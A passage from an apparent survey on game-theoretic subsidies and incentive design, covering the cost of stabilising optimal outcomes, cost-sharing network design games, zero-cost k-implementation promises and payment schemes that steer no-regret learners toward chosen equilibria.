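| 10 | 1,001 | 110 (11%) | 99 (10%) |
| 2 | 201 | 102 (51%) | 99 (49%) |
| 1.1 | 111 | 101.1 (91%) | 99 (89%) |

In the last row, the planner would pay nearly nine tenths of the optimal welfare to improve on an equilibrium that is already nearly as good as the optimum, so a sensible planner would leave the players alone. The choice is less clear in the middle row, because the stable outcome loses half of the possible welfare and preventing this loss costs just as much.

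Payments are lower when partners split equally. Suppose player i leaves the optimum, and its switch changes the value of its taste by Δw and the total joint benefit of its matches by ΔJ. Welfare cannot rise, so Δw + ΔJ ≤ 0. The player receives only half of the change in joint benefits, so its payoff changes by

Δw + ½ΔJ = ½Δw + ½(Δw + ΔJ) ≤ ½Δw.

Each payment is therefore at most half of the extra taste value the player could get elsewhere, and the total is at most half of F − A(s*). OPT is at least F, because everyone choosing their favourite would yield at least F, so the total payment is at most half of OPT. If the pairs in the middle row of the table split their benefit of 2 equally, each of the 99 players would get 1 from the match and need no payment.

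A payment also moves money from the planner to a player who can use it, whereas a bad equilibrium can waste value that nobody receives, as when a match never happens. Social welfare therefore leaves payments out. Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma (2024) treat subsidies in a similar way in *Subsidy Design for Better Social Outcomes*. They study games in which a central agent reduces some of the players' costs, such as the cost of repairing a shared road network. Their measure of social cost includes both the subsidy and what the players still pay, so handing out money cannot by itself make an outcome look better.

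But the planner has to get the money from somewhere. Balcan and colleagues stress that subsidies are typically scarce, and they prove that finding the best way to allocate them is NP-hard in their games. Raising money can also have a cost of its own, for example if a tax is expensive to collect or discourages useful activity. Suppose that raising one unit costs society an extra amount c. Paying for the optimum is then worthwhile only if c is less than the welfare gained per unit paid:

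| Game | Welfare gained over the best equilibrium | Payment | Gain per unit paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten players | 890 | 9 | 98.9 |
| Four firms | 27 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Three firms choosing between formats A and B | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 101 players, gain of 2 per match | 99 | 99 | 1 |
| 101 players, gain of 1.1 per match | 9.9 | 99 | 0.1 |

In the ten-player game, the payments would be worthwhile even if collecting the money wasted many times the amount raised, but in the last game a collection cost of 10% would be enough to cancel out the benefit.

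All these figures assume that players leave one at a time. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, study the corresponding payment when groups can leave together and divide their earnings as they like. They define the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment that keeps all players in one coalition. Suppose three players together earn 1, but any two could earn 1 without the third. Each pair must then receive at least 1 to stay. The amounts for the three pairs add up to at least 3 and count every player twice, so the players need at least 1.5 in total, and the outside payment is 0.5.

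With more players, this payment can exceed the coalition's whole value. Bachrach and colleagues prove that it can reach about √n − 1 times that value, or nine times for 100 players, even in games where two groups never lose by merging. In the social coordination game, by contrast, the payments that deter players from departing alone never exceed F, and so never exceed the optimum.

### Comparing stability factors with payments

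A planner never needs more than (α − 1)·u(s) to stabilize an α-approximate equilibrium s. This can be a large overestimate, because α describes only the player with the largest proportional gain. If α_i is the factor by which player i could improve, and all payoffs are positive, the exact cost is

K(s) = Σ (α_i − 1)·u_i(s).

The cost therefore depends on each player's factor and on how much of the total welfare that player receives. At the optimum of the ten-player game, nine players have a factor of 2, but together they receive only 9 of the 1,009 units of welfare. The payments cost 9, while the general bound for α = 2 is 1,009. So even when the stability factor is large, the payments can be small if the unstable players receive little of the welfare.

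Two outcomes with the same factor can also differ in cost. In the three-player game, the outcome with everyone on strategy 1 has a factor of √2 and costs 0.41 to stabilize. The outcome with player 1 at home and the other two on strategy 3 has the same factor but costs 0.59, which player 3 would need to stay. It costs more even though its welfare is lower, at 4.83 instead of 5.41.

These bounds also help a planner decide which outcome to pay for. Stabilizing the approximation algorithm's outcome costs at most (α − 1)·ρ·OPT, and stabilizing the optimum costs at most ρ/(α − 1)·OPT. At α = 2 both limits are ρ·OPT, so a planner with enough money to guarantee the stability of the 2-approximate equilibrium can stabilize the optimum instead, if they can find it. At α = 1.618 and ρ = 0.1, the limits are about 6% and 16% of OPT, but the optimum has ten times the welfare of the algorithm's outcome.

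Stability factors also change when every payoff rises by the same amount. If each player in the ten-player game received an extra 100 whatever it did, the nine unstable players would compare 101 with 102 instead of 1 with 2. The optimum would become a 1.01-approximate equilibrium, but those players would still leave it, and the planner would still have to pay 9. Payments therefore have to depend on what players choose. Giving everyone 100 unconditionally would cost the planner 1,000 without changing anyone's behaviour.

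Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, raise the same objection to the price of anarchy, which can also change when one player's utility is multiplied by a positive number. In one example, tripling a player's payoffs raises the price of anarchy from 1.5 to 1.625. They propose measuring welfare by a product of the players' gains over a baseline, because such rescaling then cancels out.

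Describing payments as a percentage of the optimum does not avoid this problem. Adding 100 for each of the ten players lowers the payment of 9 from 0.9% to 0.4% of the optimum, though the planner still pays 9. If the extra amounts count as tastes, they also raise the upper limit F from 118 to 1,118. A planner can correct for this by subtracting each player's lowest taste from all of that player's tastes. This leaves every deviation gain unchanged and tightens the limit to the sum of the differences between each player's highest and lowest taste.

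However, a payment depends on the unit of measurement, whereas a stability factor does not. If all payoffs in the three-player game were 1,000 times larger, the smallest possible improvement factor would still be √2, but the planner would have to pay at least 414. So no fixed sum is enough for every social coordination game, although a factor of 1.618 is. *Multi-Leader Congestion Games with an Adversary* (2021) makes the same point about fixed amounts for a class of congestion games. For any fixed amount, a game without an equilibrium can be scaled up until some player can gain more than that amount in every outcome.

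## Subsidies in networks whose cost is shared

In the social coordination game, the planner pays individual players. When players build a network together, the planner can instead pay for part of the network, for example by contributing to the cost of a cable that several companies use. Every company that uses the cable then pays less, including those that would have kept using it without the subsidy.

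### Splitting the cost of each link

In the paper that introduced the name "price of stability", Anshelevich and colleagues study a game in which each player needs a path between two points of a network. Players who use the same link split its cost equally. If link e costs c_e and n_e players use it, player i pays

C_i = Σ c_e/n_e,

where the sum runs over the links on its path. All payments together exactly cover the links in use, so the optimum is the cheapest network that connects everyone. The price of stability is now the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the cost of this network.

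The cheapest network may be unstable. Suppose ten players can share a link that costs 1.01, and player i can also buy a link of its own for 1/i. If everyone shares, each pays 0.101, but player 10 can get its own link for 0.1, so it leaves. The other nine then pay 0.112 each, and player 9 leaves for its own link at 0.111. This continues until nobody shares, and the total cost has risen from 1.01 to

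1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.93.

A subsidy of 0.01 on the shared link would prevent this, because everyone's share would fall to 0.1. Paying player 10 directly would cost only 0.001, since the others have no reason to leave while player 10 stays.

Anshelevich and colleagues show that the price of stability is at most the harmonic number H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 players. Their potential function is the sum of c_e·H(n_e) over all links. Each improving move lowers the potential by exactly the amount the player saves. A network's potential is at least its cost and at most H(n) times its cost. So if players start from the cheapest network and keep making improving moves, they reach an equilibrium that costs at most H(n) times as much.

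The loss is smaller in broadcast games, where links work in both directions and every point except a common destination has one player who wants to reach it. Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli prove in *The Price of Stability for Undirected Broadcast Network Design* that the price of stability in these games stays below a constant, however many players there are.

### The cheapest network as an approximate equilibrium

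The earlier result that the cheapest network is always a 3-approximate equilibrium applies to a different game. In Anshelevich and colleagues' game, players choose how much to offer for each link, and anyone can use a link once the offers cover its cost. Because players choose their own offers, an exact equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two players each want to connect a different pair of opposite corners of a square whose sides cost 1 each. Three sides are enough to connect both pairs, and both players need the middle one. But a player who contributes to the middle side also pays 1 for another side, and would pay less by buying only the fourth side.

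If all players want to reach a common destination, however, letting them choose their contributions works better than splitting the cost equally. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that some division of the cost makes the cheapest network an exact equilibrium in this case. For the general case, their efficient algorithm finds a network that costs at most twice the optimum, with a stability factor of about 4.65.

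With equal splitting, the factor depends on the number of players, n. Albers and Lenzner show in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Network Design* that when all players share a destination and links work in both directions, the cheapest network is an H(n)-approximate equilibrium. A player who switches to a detour whose new links cost q would have to pay all of q. The part of the path that the player would bypass can be divided into stretches, with the number of users constant within each stretch. Each stretch costs at most q, because otherwise replacing it with the detour would make the network cheaper. The number of users rises from one stretch to the next, so the player currently pays at most q + q/2 + q/3 + … for the bypassed part, which is at most H(n)·q.

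If each player has its own pair of points to connect, the factor can grow in proportion to n, and if links work in only one direction, it has no limit. Approximate stability is of little use in these cases. Even with a common destination, a factor of H(n) means that one of 100 players might be able to cut its cost by four fifths.

### Why 37% is enough

In *Enforcing efficient equilibria in network design games via subsidies*, first released in 2011, Augustine, Caragiannis and colleagues (2018) ask how much a planner must spend to remove such temptations completely. The planner pays part of the cost of some links, and the users split the rest. In a broadcast game, subsidies of 1/e (about 37%) of the cheapest network's cost are always enough.

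A ring shows where this number comes from. The destination and n players form a ring of n + 1 links, each costing 1. The planner wants everyone to use the path that leaves out one of the two links at the destination. The farthest player is the only user of its first link, shares the second with one other player, and so on. It pays H(n) in total, but could buy the missing link for 1 instead.

A unit of subsidy on a link with k users lowers the farthest player's cost by 1/k. The planner should therefore start with the links that have the fewest users. If the m least-shared links become free, the farthest player still pays

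1/(m + 1) + … + 1/n ≈ ln(n/m).

This is at most 1 if m is at least about n/e.

For ten players, making three links free lowers the farthest player's cost from 2.93 to 1.096. The planner then pays 0.38 towards the link with four users, which lowers that cost to 1. The total subsidy is 3.38, or 34% of the path's cost. No other player wants to leave the path either, since each now pays at most 1 and going the other way round would cost at least 1.

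If the planner could pay players individually, as in the social coordination game, it would need less. Without subsidies, only the two farthest of the ten players want to leave, and they would save 1.93 and 0.43. The difference grows with the size of the ring:

| | 10 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the path | 10 | 100 |
| What the farthest player pays without help | 2.93 | 5.19 |
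| Least subsidy on links | 3.4 | 36.5 |
| Least payment to individual players | 2.4 | 11.4 |

Link subsidies are less targeted, but the planner only has to reduce the price of a link and does not need to treat the link's users differently.

The subsidy needed in the ring also depends on which network the planner chooses. If ten players leave out the link opposite the destination, they form two arms of five. The player at the end of each arm pays 2.28 and would pay 2.45 by crossing to the other arm, so this network is stable without a subsidy, and it costs the same as the long path. Albers and Lenzner use a nearly identical ring in which the link missing from the long path costs slightly more than 1. The long path alone is then cheapest, but the planner could still avoid almost the whole subsidy by accepting a very slightly more expensive network.

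To prove that 37% is enough in every broadcast game, Augustine and colleagues split the costs into layers. If some links cost 2 and others 5, the first layer contains a cost of 2 for every link, and the second contains another 3 for the links that cost 5. Within a layer, each link costs either nothing or the same amount c. The planner subsidises the least-shared links until no player pays more than c in that layer. A player then saves nothing in that layer by taking a detour that includes a new link of cost c. If all the new links in a detour are free, the links it bypasses must be free too, because otherwise the network would not have been the cheapest.

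To add up the subsidies, the proof replaces a player's share c/k of an unsubsidised link with the larger amount c·ln(k/(k − 1)). Along a path, these logarithms combine so that the total subsidy depends only on how many links cost c, not on how the network branches. This total is therefore the same as for a single long path, 1/e of the layer's cost. Adding up the layers gives 1/e of the total cost.

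### Links that are free or full price

Augustine and colleagues show that a planner who can only pay for a link completely or not at all may need to spend 61% of the network's cost. In their example, a long chain of cheap links, costing 1.58 in total, starts at the destination. One more link, costing 1, connects the last player to the end of the chain. This player could instead buy a direct link to the destination for 1, and the player before it could buy a direct link for the price of a single cheap link.

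If the planner does not pay for the expensive link, the last player already pays 1 for it and will leave unless the whole chain is free, which costs the planner 1.58. If the planner does pay for the link, the player before the last is in the same position as the farthest player on the ring, so the planner also has to pay for 37% of the chain, for a total of 1 + 0.58 = 1.58. Either way, the planner spends 61% of the network's total cost of 2.58. Augustine and colleagues suspect that 61% is always enough, but they could not prove even that the planner never has to pay for the entire network.

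### What a planner can compute

For a given network, the number of users of each link is fixed, so each player's cost and the cost of every alternative path are linear functions of the subsidies. A linear program can therefore find the least subsidies efficiently, even if players have separate pairs of points to connect. In broadcast games, the program only needs constraints ensuring that no player would gain by taking one unused link to a neighbouring point and following the network from there.

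All-or-nothing subsidies are much harder to optimise. Augustine and colleagues prove that approximating the minimum total subsidy within any factor is NP-hard, even in broadcast games.

Choosing the network is also hard. With a budget of zero, the planner would have to find out whether any of the cheapest networks is stable, which is NP-hard in broadcast games too. The proof uses bin packing, the problem of deciding whether items of different sizes can fill a number of bins exactly. Each bin becomes a chain of links to the destination, with a bypass next to it. The bypass is priced so that the player at the end of the chain prefers the chain only if at least C other players connect through it, where C is the size of a bin. Each item becomes a group of players who all have to join the same chain. There are just enough players in these groups to give each chain C, so a stable cheapest network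 exists only if the groups fill every chain exactly.

In broadcast games, it is easy to find a cheapest network, so a planner who can spend 37% of its cost on subsidies can always make it stable. Augustine and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm could find a stable network with a much smaller budget.

Making the best outcome stable does not rule out worse equilibria. Balcan and colleagues study a planner who wants every equilibrium to be optimal and can subsidise only a limited number of options. Imagine buses that each cost 1 to run and serve certain districts. Each district has two commuters, who can also take separate taxis for 1 each. If the free buses leave out a district, its commuters may both take taxis, because riding a bus alone would also cost 1. Yet they could share a bus for a total of 1. The planner therefore has to find a few buses that together serve every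 district, which is the NP-hard set cover problem. (The proof by Balcan and colleagues has one commuter per district and relies on an outcome that is not actually an equilibrium. A second commuter repairs the argument.)

New information can also raise the total cost. In another of their examples, two commuters share a bus that costs 5. The first could drive for 4. The second has two alternatives, one costing 2 and the other 6, but does not know which is which. Both take the bus and pay 2.5 each. If the second commuter learns which alternative is cheaper and switches to it, the first then drives, and the total rises from 5 to 6. Balcan and colleagues propose a subsidy of just over 3, which makes the bus the second commuter's best choice even when riding alone. A subsidy of just over 1 would be enough, because the first commuter would then take the bus whatever the second did, and the second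 would pay less than 2 by joining.

### Learning subsidies from experience

A planner who faces many similar games does not have to solve each one from scratch. Balcan and colleagues assume that the games come from a fixed but unknown distribution, and that the planner chooses the subsidies that would have worked best in past games. For cost-sharing games with N players and A options, where no cost or subsidy exceeds H, the number of past games needed to come within ε of the best expected cost grows at most in proportion to

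A³·log A·N·H²/ε².

Halving the permitted error thus requires about four times as many games. Finding the best subsidies for the past games is still hard, but the planner can reuse the solution. Balcan and colleagues also consider games that arrive one at a time and need not come from a fixed distribution. For their repair game, but not for cost sharing, they prove that the planner can then do nearly as well on average as with the best fixed subsidy.

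In more recent work, the planner learns about the players as they play. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, consider a planner that does not know the utilities of a group of no-regret learners but can observe and pay them. By varying the payments, the planner can learn every utility to any desired precision, in a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the game. It can then steer the players to an equilibrium of its choice. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) covers games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions. The planner estimates how the players' costs change with their actions from the equilibria that its incentives produce, and uses these estimates to set the next incentives.

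## Promises that leave only the good outcome rational

A payment equal to a player's deviation gain keeps the player at the best outcome as long as everyone else is there too, but a player who doubts the others may still stay away. In the four-firm game, payments of 1 each to firms 3 and 4 make it stable for all four firms to share firm 2's format. But suppose each firm is on its own format when the planner offers these payments. Firm 3 gets 11 where it is and would get only the planner's 1 on firm 2's format, because firm 1 isn't there to match. Firm 4 is in the same position, and firm 1 would lose 11 and gain 10 by joining another firm. No firm moves, so welfare stays at 44 instead of rising to 71.

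Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore ask for more than an equilibrium, because an equilibrium strategy makes sense only to a player who expects the others to play their part. A dominated strategy is a bad choice whatever the player expects, because some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. The planner aims to promise payments that leave each player only one undominated strategy. Monderer and Tennenholtz call this k-implementation, where k is the most the planner has to pay when the players choose those strategies. The payments can depend on what everyone does, and most are promised for outcomes that will not occur.

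### An example in which the planner pays nothing

Two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider, such as two communication lines. An agent gets 6 if it is alone on the fast provider and 4 if it is alone on the slow one. If both choose the same provider, its speed halves, so each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. Either outcome in which the agents choose different providers is an equilibrium, but both would like the fast provider and may end up sharing it.

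The planner promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. The table gives agent 1's payoff first:

| | Agent 2 on fast | Agent 2 on slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 on fast | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 on slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

Whatever the other agent does, agent 1 now does better on the fast provider (13 against 4, or 6 against 2) and agent 2 does better on the slow one (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). They therefore choose different providers, which triggers neither promise, so the planner pays nothing.

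Smaller promises, of 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2, would also work. Agent 1 gains from using the slow provider only when agent 2 is on the fast one, and the gain is 4 − 3 = 1. Agent 2 gains from using the fast provider only when agent 1 is on the slow one, and the gain is 6 − 2 = 4.

This scheme always gives agent 1 the better provider. For a fairer result, the planner can toss a coin, tell each agent which provider to use, and promise a large payment to an agent who follows this advice when the other does not. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that such a scheme costs nothing for any correlated equilibrium, which is a random plan that each player wants to follow if the others do. With the coin toss, each agent gets 5 on average. If the agents randomized independently, in equilibrium each would choose the fast provider with probability 4/5 and get only 3.6 on average, because they would often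 choose the same provider.

### Why the promises add nothing to the cost

Let z be the outcome the planner wants, and let V_i(x) be the nonnegative payment it promises player i in outcome x. In a finite game, z_i can be player i's only undominated strategy only if it dominates all the others. It must then be a best response when the other players follow z. As before, this means V_i(z) must be at least player i's deviation gain, and promising payments for player i's other strategies could only raise this minimum. The planner must therefore pay at least the sum of these gains.

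It doesn't have to pay more either. The planner can promise player i nothing for other strategies and, for z_i, the amount

V_i(z_i, x_−i) = max_k u_i(k, x_−i) − u_i(z_i, x_−i),

where x_−i stands for whatever the others do. (The last formula in the published proof has z_−i on the right-hand side, but the line before it is correct.) With these promises, z_i is a best response to every choice the others could make. A small bonus in one outcome where another player departs from z also makes z_i strictly better than each alternative at least once. If everyone then plays z, the planner pays each player exactly its deviation gain.

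The total is K(z), the same amount that makes z an equilibrium, so the planner can rule out every other outcome without paying anything extra. In the location game, for example, the planner can bring all ten firms to one place for free, because that outcome is already an equilibrium.

Finding the cheapest promises is harder when the planner would accept any of several outcomes. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this problem is NP-hard, even with two players. They also consider a version in which every permitted outcome must remain rational, and give an algorithm that they say solves it efficiently. But *Game Implementation* (2022) only conjectures that this version is in NP, which would follow if the algorithm were correct.

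### The promises behind a payment of 2

Although the promises cost nothing extra if all goes well, they can be large. Suppose the planner wants all four firms on firm 2's format. The formula for V_i gives these amounts:

| Firm | Payment if all comply | Largest promise | When the largest promise falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 41 | The other three use firm 1's format |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Never |
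| 3 | 1 | 21 | Firm 1 uses firm 3's format |
| 4 | 1 | 21 | Firm 1 uses firm 4's format |

Firm 1 needs the largest promise because it is the only firm that gains from matching all the others. If the others all chose firm 1's own format, firm 1 would get 11 + 30 = 41 by choosing it too and nothing by choosing firm 2's format. The planner expects to pay 2, but firm 1 has to believe that the planner could and would pay 41. The largest promises cannot all fall due at once, and the most the planner could owe in total in any single outcome is also 41.

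The planner can promise less if the firms reason about each other. Using its own format is a dominant strategy for firm 2, even without a promise. If firm 1 relies on firm 2 to do so, the worst case for firm 1 is that firms 3 and 4 use firm 1's format. Firm 1 would then get 31 on its own format and 10 on firm 2's, so a promise of 21 is enough. Firms 3 and 4 can work out that firm 1 will comply, so promises of 1 each are enough for them. This halves the planner's exposure, but the scheme now depends on what the firms believe about each other's rationality.

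Monderer and Tennenholtz describe the planner's reliability as its only source of power. A planner with a budget of 2 and no credit could not make the promise of 41 believable, so a firm that doubts the others would be in the same position as without the promise. The planner also has to observe what all the players did, because these promises depend on it. To pay a deviation gain, it only needs to see whether the recipient complied.

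If a system fails or a player makes a mistake, the planner may have to pay a promise it never expected to keep. Players can also collude. In the two-provider example with promises of 10, both agents could use the fast provider and collect 16 between them instead of 10, and the planner would have to pay 10. With promises of 1 and 4, colluding would bring them at most 8, so a planner has good reason to promise no more than necessary. Monderer and Tennenholtz also warn that several planners with different aims would create a new game among themselves.

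### When players have private information

With full information, a large enough payment can bring about any outcome. This is no longer true when players know things that the planner doesn't. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, player 1 privately learns which of two situations, s or t, it is in and then chooses U or D. The planner wants U in situation s and D in situation t. Player 1 wants the same as long as player 2 plays its part. If player 2 departs from the plan, however, player 1's payoffs are:

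| Situation | U | D |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 7 |
| t | 5 | 4 |

The planner sees player 1's choice but not the situation, so it has to make the same promises in both. Let it promise x for U and y for D if player 2 departs. To make the desired choices dominant, it needs

0 + x ≥ 7 + y and 4 + y ≥ 5 + x.

The first condition requires x to exceed y by at least 7, while the second requires y to exceed x by at least 1. No promises, however large, satisfy both, even though the plan is an equilibrium in every situation.

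The difficulty is that the right choice depends on the private information. If the planner wants the same choice in every case, it can pay enough for the worst case, but this is often more than necessary.

Monderer and Tennenholtz also find an important case in which zero-cost implementation is possible even with private information. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, bidders report what each bundle of goods is worth to them, and each pays the loss that its presence causes the others. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy, but with 20 goods it requires more than a million numbers. In other equilibria, bidders report values only for a limited family of bundles. The planner can't tell whether such a report is honest, but it can check that the report has the right form. It promises a large payment to each bidder who uses this form if any other bidder does not. If the auction never gives bidders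 goods that add nothing to their reported value, honest reporting within the limited form becomes dominant, and the planner pays nothing.

### Paying players in sequence

Often a planner can base a payment only on what the recipient does, and then has to spend money to rule out bad outcomes. Economists study this problem as contracting with externalities, in which a principal makes offers to several agents whose decisions affect each other. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines what changes if the principal is not allowed to coordinate the agents on the equilibrium she prefers, or is not allowed to offer them different contracts.

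The location game shows how much both restrictions can matter. Suppose the planner wants all ten firms in firm 1's favourite place. Using the idea behind "divide and conquer" offers, it puts the firms in order and pays each one enough to come even if all later firms gather somewhere else. Each firm can count on the earlier ones to come, because their payments already make coming their best choice.

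| Firm | Certain payoff in the chosen place | Best possible payoff elsewhere | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 to 10 | 5 or more | 5 or less | 0 |

The divide-and-conquer planner pays 28, or 31% of the optimal welfare of 91. Half of the firms get nothing, although all the firms are nearly identical. If the planner had to offer every firm the same amount, it would have to offer 8 each, for a total of 80. A planner that could count on the firms to choose the good equilibrium would pay nothing. A planner whose promises could depend on everyone's choices would also pay nothing, but it would have to promise some firms up to 10. The divide-and-conquer planner never owes more than the 28 it expects to pay.

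The order of the players also affects the cost. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* studies games with a weighted potential function, such as those that satisfy the correlated coordination condition. Its scheme starts with the lowest-weight players. The scheme is optimal when the planner must assume something more pessimistic than players reaching the outcome with the highest potential.

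In the ten-player game, player 1 has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1. If the planner starts with the nine light players, each needs 3 to be certain to choose strategy 1, because it would get nothing there without player 1 and could get up to 3 on its own strategy. Player 1 then follows without payment, so the total is 27. If the planner started with player 1, it would have to pay that player 800, since the other nine might all choose another strategy, where player 1 could get 900 instead of 100. The nine would then need 1 each, for a total of 809.

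Later players accept less because they can rely on the earlier ones, so they need to know what the planner has offered the earlier players. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when offers are public, but not when offers are private and agents hold passive beliefs, meaning that an agent who receives an unexpected offer doesn't change its view of what the others received.

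### Agents that learn

So far, the players have worked out which strategies are dominated. Software agents that play the same game many times may instead learn from experience. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a planner can lead such agents to a chosen equilibrium, assuming only that the agents are no-regret learners. The planner succeeds if both its average payment per round and the share of rounds in which players depart from the target shrink to zero over time.

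Learning agents often need this help. In a stag hunt, players do best if they all hunt the stag, but hunting a hare is safer because it doesn't depend on the others. Zhang and colleagues simulated a two-player version from four starting points. Without payments, the players ended up at the worse equilibrium from three of the four starting points.

A planner with a fixed total budget can fail however long the game lasts. Suppose two players have a good equilibrium, in which both choose B, and a worse one, in which both choose A. After an initial phase, they choose A in every round unless the planner's offers give one of them a reason to switch. When the offers do, the players pick an outcome that costs the planner more than ½. A budget of 50 therefore runs out after at most 100 such rounds, and the players choose A from then on. They still count as no-regret learners, because 100 rounds of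 regret are negligible when averaged over a million rounds. So the total budget has to grow with the length of the game, though it can grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

The scheme of Zhang and colleagues for games in which everyone moves once, at the same time, builds on k-implementation. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the target is an equilibrium in pure strategies. In each round, player i receives:

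- a small reward α, if everyone follows the target
- α + 1, if player i follows it but someone else does not
- nothing, if player i does not follow it

The 1 compensates player i for anything they could lose by following the target when others don't. Zero-cost promises alone would make the target strategy only weakly dominant, so a learner might keep using another strategy that does equally well. With the reward, following the target is always better by at least α.

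This limits how often players depart. Let r be each player's average regret per round, counting the planner's payments. Every departure costs a player at least α compared with following the target, so it can depart in at most a share r/α of the rounds. With two players, the average payment to each is at most

α + r/α,

because the planner pays compensation only when the other player departs. A large reward is expensive in itself, while a small one leads to more departures and more compensation. The bound is lowest at α = √r. Regret typically falls in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so payments and departures both fall in proportion to T^(−1/4). If r is exactly 1/√T, the limits are:

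| Rounds | Reward α | Departures per player | Average payment per player | Total payment per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 | 2,000,000 |

The average payment falls by a factor of 10, but the total rises by a factor of 1,000. Steering can therefore be expensive over a long period even if the average payment vanishes.

### When the planner sees only the path of play

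In a sequential game, the planner usually observes players' moves but not what they would have done in situations that never arose. With only this information, it can't always make the target dominant using payments that vanish on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any fixed limit on the payment per round, there is a game in which steering fails.

The example is a stag hunt with n players. Chance picks one of n + 1 equally likely cases. In n of them, one player chooses alone and gets ½ for Hare and 0 for Stag. In the remaining case, the players choose one after another, starting with a random player. If all of them choose Stag, each gets 1, but if any player chooses Hare, the game ends immediately and everyone gets 0. Players can't tell which case they are in. Both "everyone chooses Stag" and "everyone chooses Hare" are equilibria, and the first has twice the welfare of the second.

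Suppose there are 100 players and all of them choose Hare. A player who switches to Stag loses ½ whenever it chooses alone, which happens with probability 1/101. The planner could compensate it in that case, but the case would arise just as often after everyone had switched to Stag, so the planner would have to keep paying. The planner could otherwise pay only when the player goes first in the group hunt, chooses Stag, and the next player chooses Hare. This happens 1/100 as often as choosing alone, so the payment has to exceed 50, even though no player can get more than 1 from the game itself. The payment would have to be larger with more players.

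Steering is possible if the limit on payments can grow over time. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, each player receives a small reward if everyone has followed the target along the observed path. If someone has departed, those who followed it receive a large amount P instead. Each player's incentives depend on whether the others already follow the target, so the proof requires showing that they can all converge together. If P grows in proportion to T^(1/8), where T is the number of rounds, the average payment falls in proportion to T^(−1/8) and departures in proportion to T^(−1/4). Halving the bound on the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times when players move simultaneously.

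In experiments, much smaller payments were enough. Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme on three-player Kuhn poker, a smuggling game called Sheriff, a small version of Battleship and a ridesharing game. The players used CFR+, a standard learning algorithm for such games, and the planner paid nothing in the first ten rounds. Because the theoretical values of P are extreme, the planner used a constant P and adjusted the reward according to how closely the players followed the target. In most cases, a P of 8 or less led the players to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. Larger values worked faster but cost more. The stag hunt with many players shows that small payments can't be enough in every game, but the benchmark games seem to be far from the worst case.

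Zhang and colleagues give a game in which payments that vanish on average can't lead players to a mixed equilibrium unless the planner also recommends actions. When the planner does, following the recommendations becomes a pure strategy, so the same payment schemes apply to mixed and correlated equilibria.

### Targets that need permanent payments

Payments in these schemes can shrink towards zero only because the target is an equilibrium of the original game, so once the players have settled there, none of them gains by leaving. If the target is not an equilibrium, some player would gain by deviating in every round, and the planner has to keep paying to prevent it. To hold the four firms on a shared format, the planner has to pay 2 per round for as long as they play, or two million over a million rounds.

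*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) gives a game in which a planner can influence players through information and payments. The planner can't reach its target if the average payment shrinks to zero over time, so it has to keep paying a constant average amount.

In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang and colleagues therefore let the planner weigh permanent payments against what it gains from them. They define a correlated equilibrium with payments, in which every player wants to follow its recommendation given what the planner pays. The planner looks for the equilibrium with the highest value to itself after payments. Against some no-regret learners, it can't do better than this in the long run, even if it knows the game exactly. Their algorithm comes within order T^(−1/4) of this value without knowing the players' utilities in advance.

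The algorithm learns a player's utilities by trying to make the player indifferent between actions. It keeps the sum of its payments for the different actions fixed, and in each round it shifts money away from the actions the player uses most. Suppose one action is worth 0.7 to the player and another 0.3. The average payments then approach 0.8 and 1.2, which bring both actions to 1.5, so the 0.4 difference between the payments gives the difference between the utilities. With several players, the planner learns one player's utilities at a time and pays the others to keep their actions fixed. It then adds a small margin to its steering payments to allow for errors in its estimates.

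Direct payments make it much easier to steer a learner. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies a planner that can influence a learner only through the planner's own moves in the game. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper's finding that such a planner can't in general work out the learner's utilities without further assumptions or knowledge of the learning algorithm.

The 2023 work on steering left open whether a planner that sees only the path of play could find the best equilibrium of a sequential game while steering players towards it. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, show that it can, even if it doesn't know the players' utilities. Their planner uses about T^(3/4) of the T rounds to learn, or roughly 32,000 out of a million. In these rounds, it tests two different bonuses for a particular action and checks how often the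 player takes it. Each pair of tests narrows the range of possible values by at least 22%. In the other rounds, it recommends actions based on its current estimates and pays players for following them. Departures from the recommendations and the planner's shortfall from the best equilibrium both fall roughly as T^(−1/4), while average payments fall roughly as T^(−1/8).

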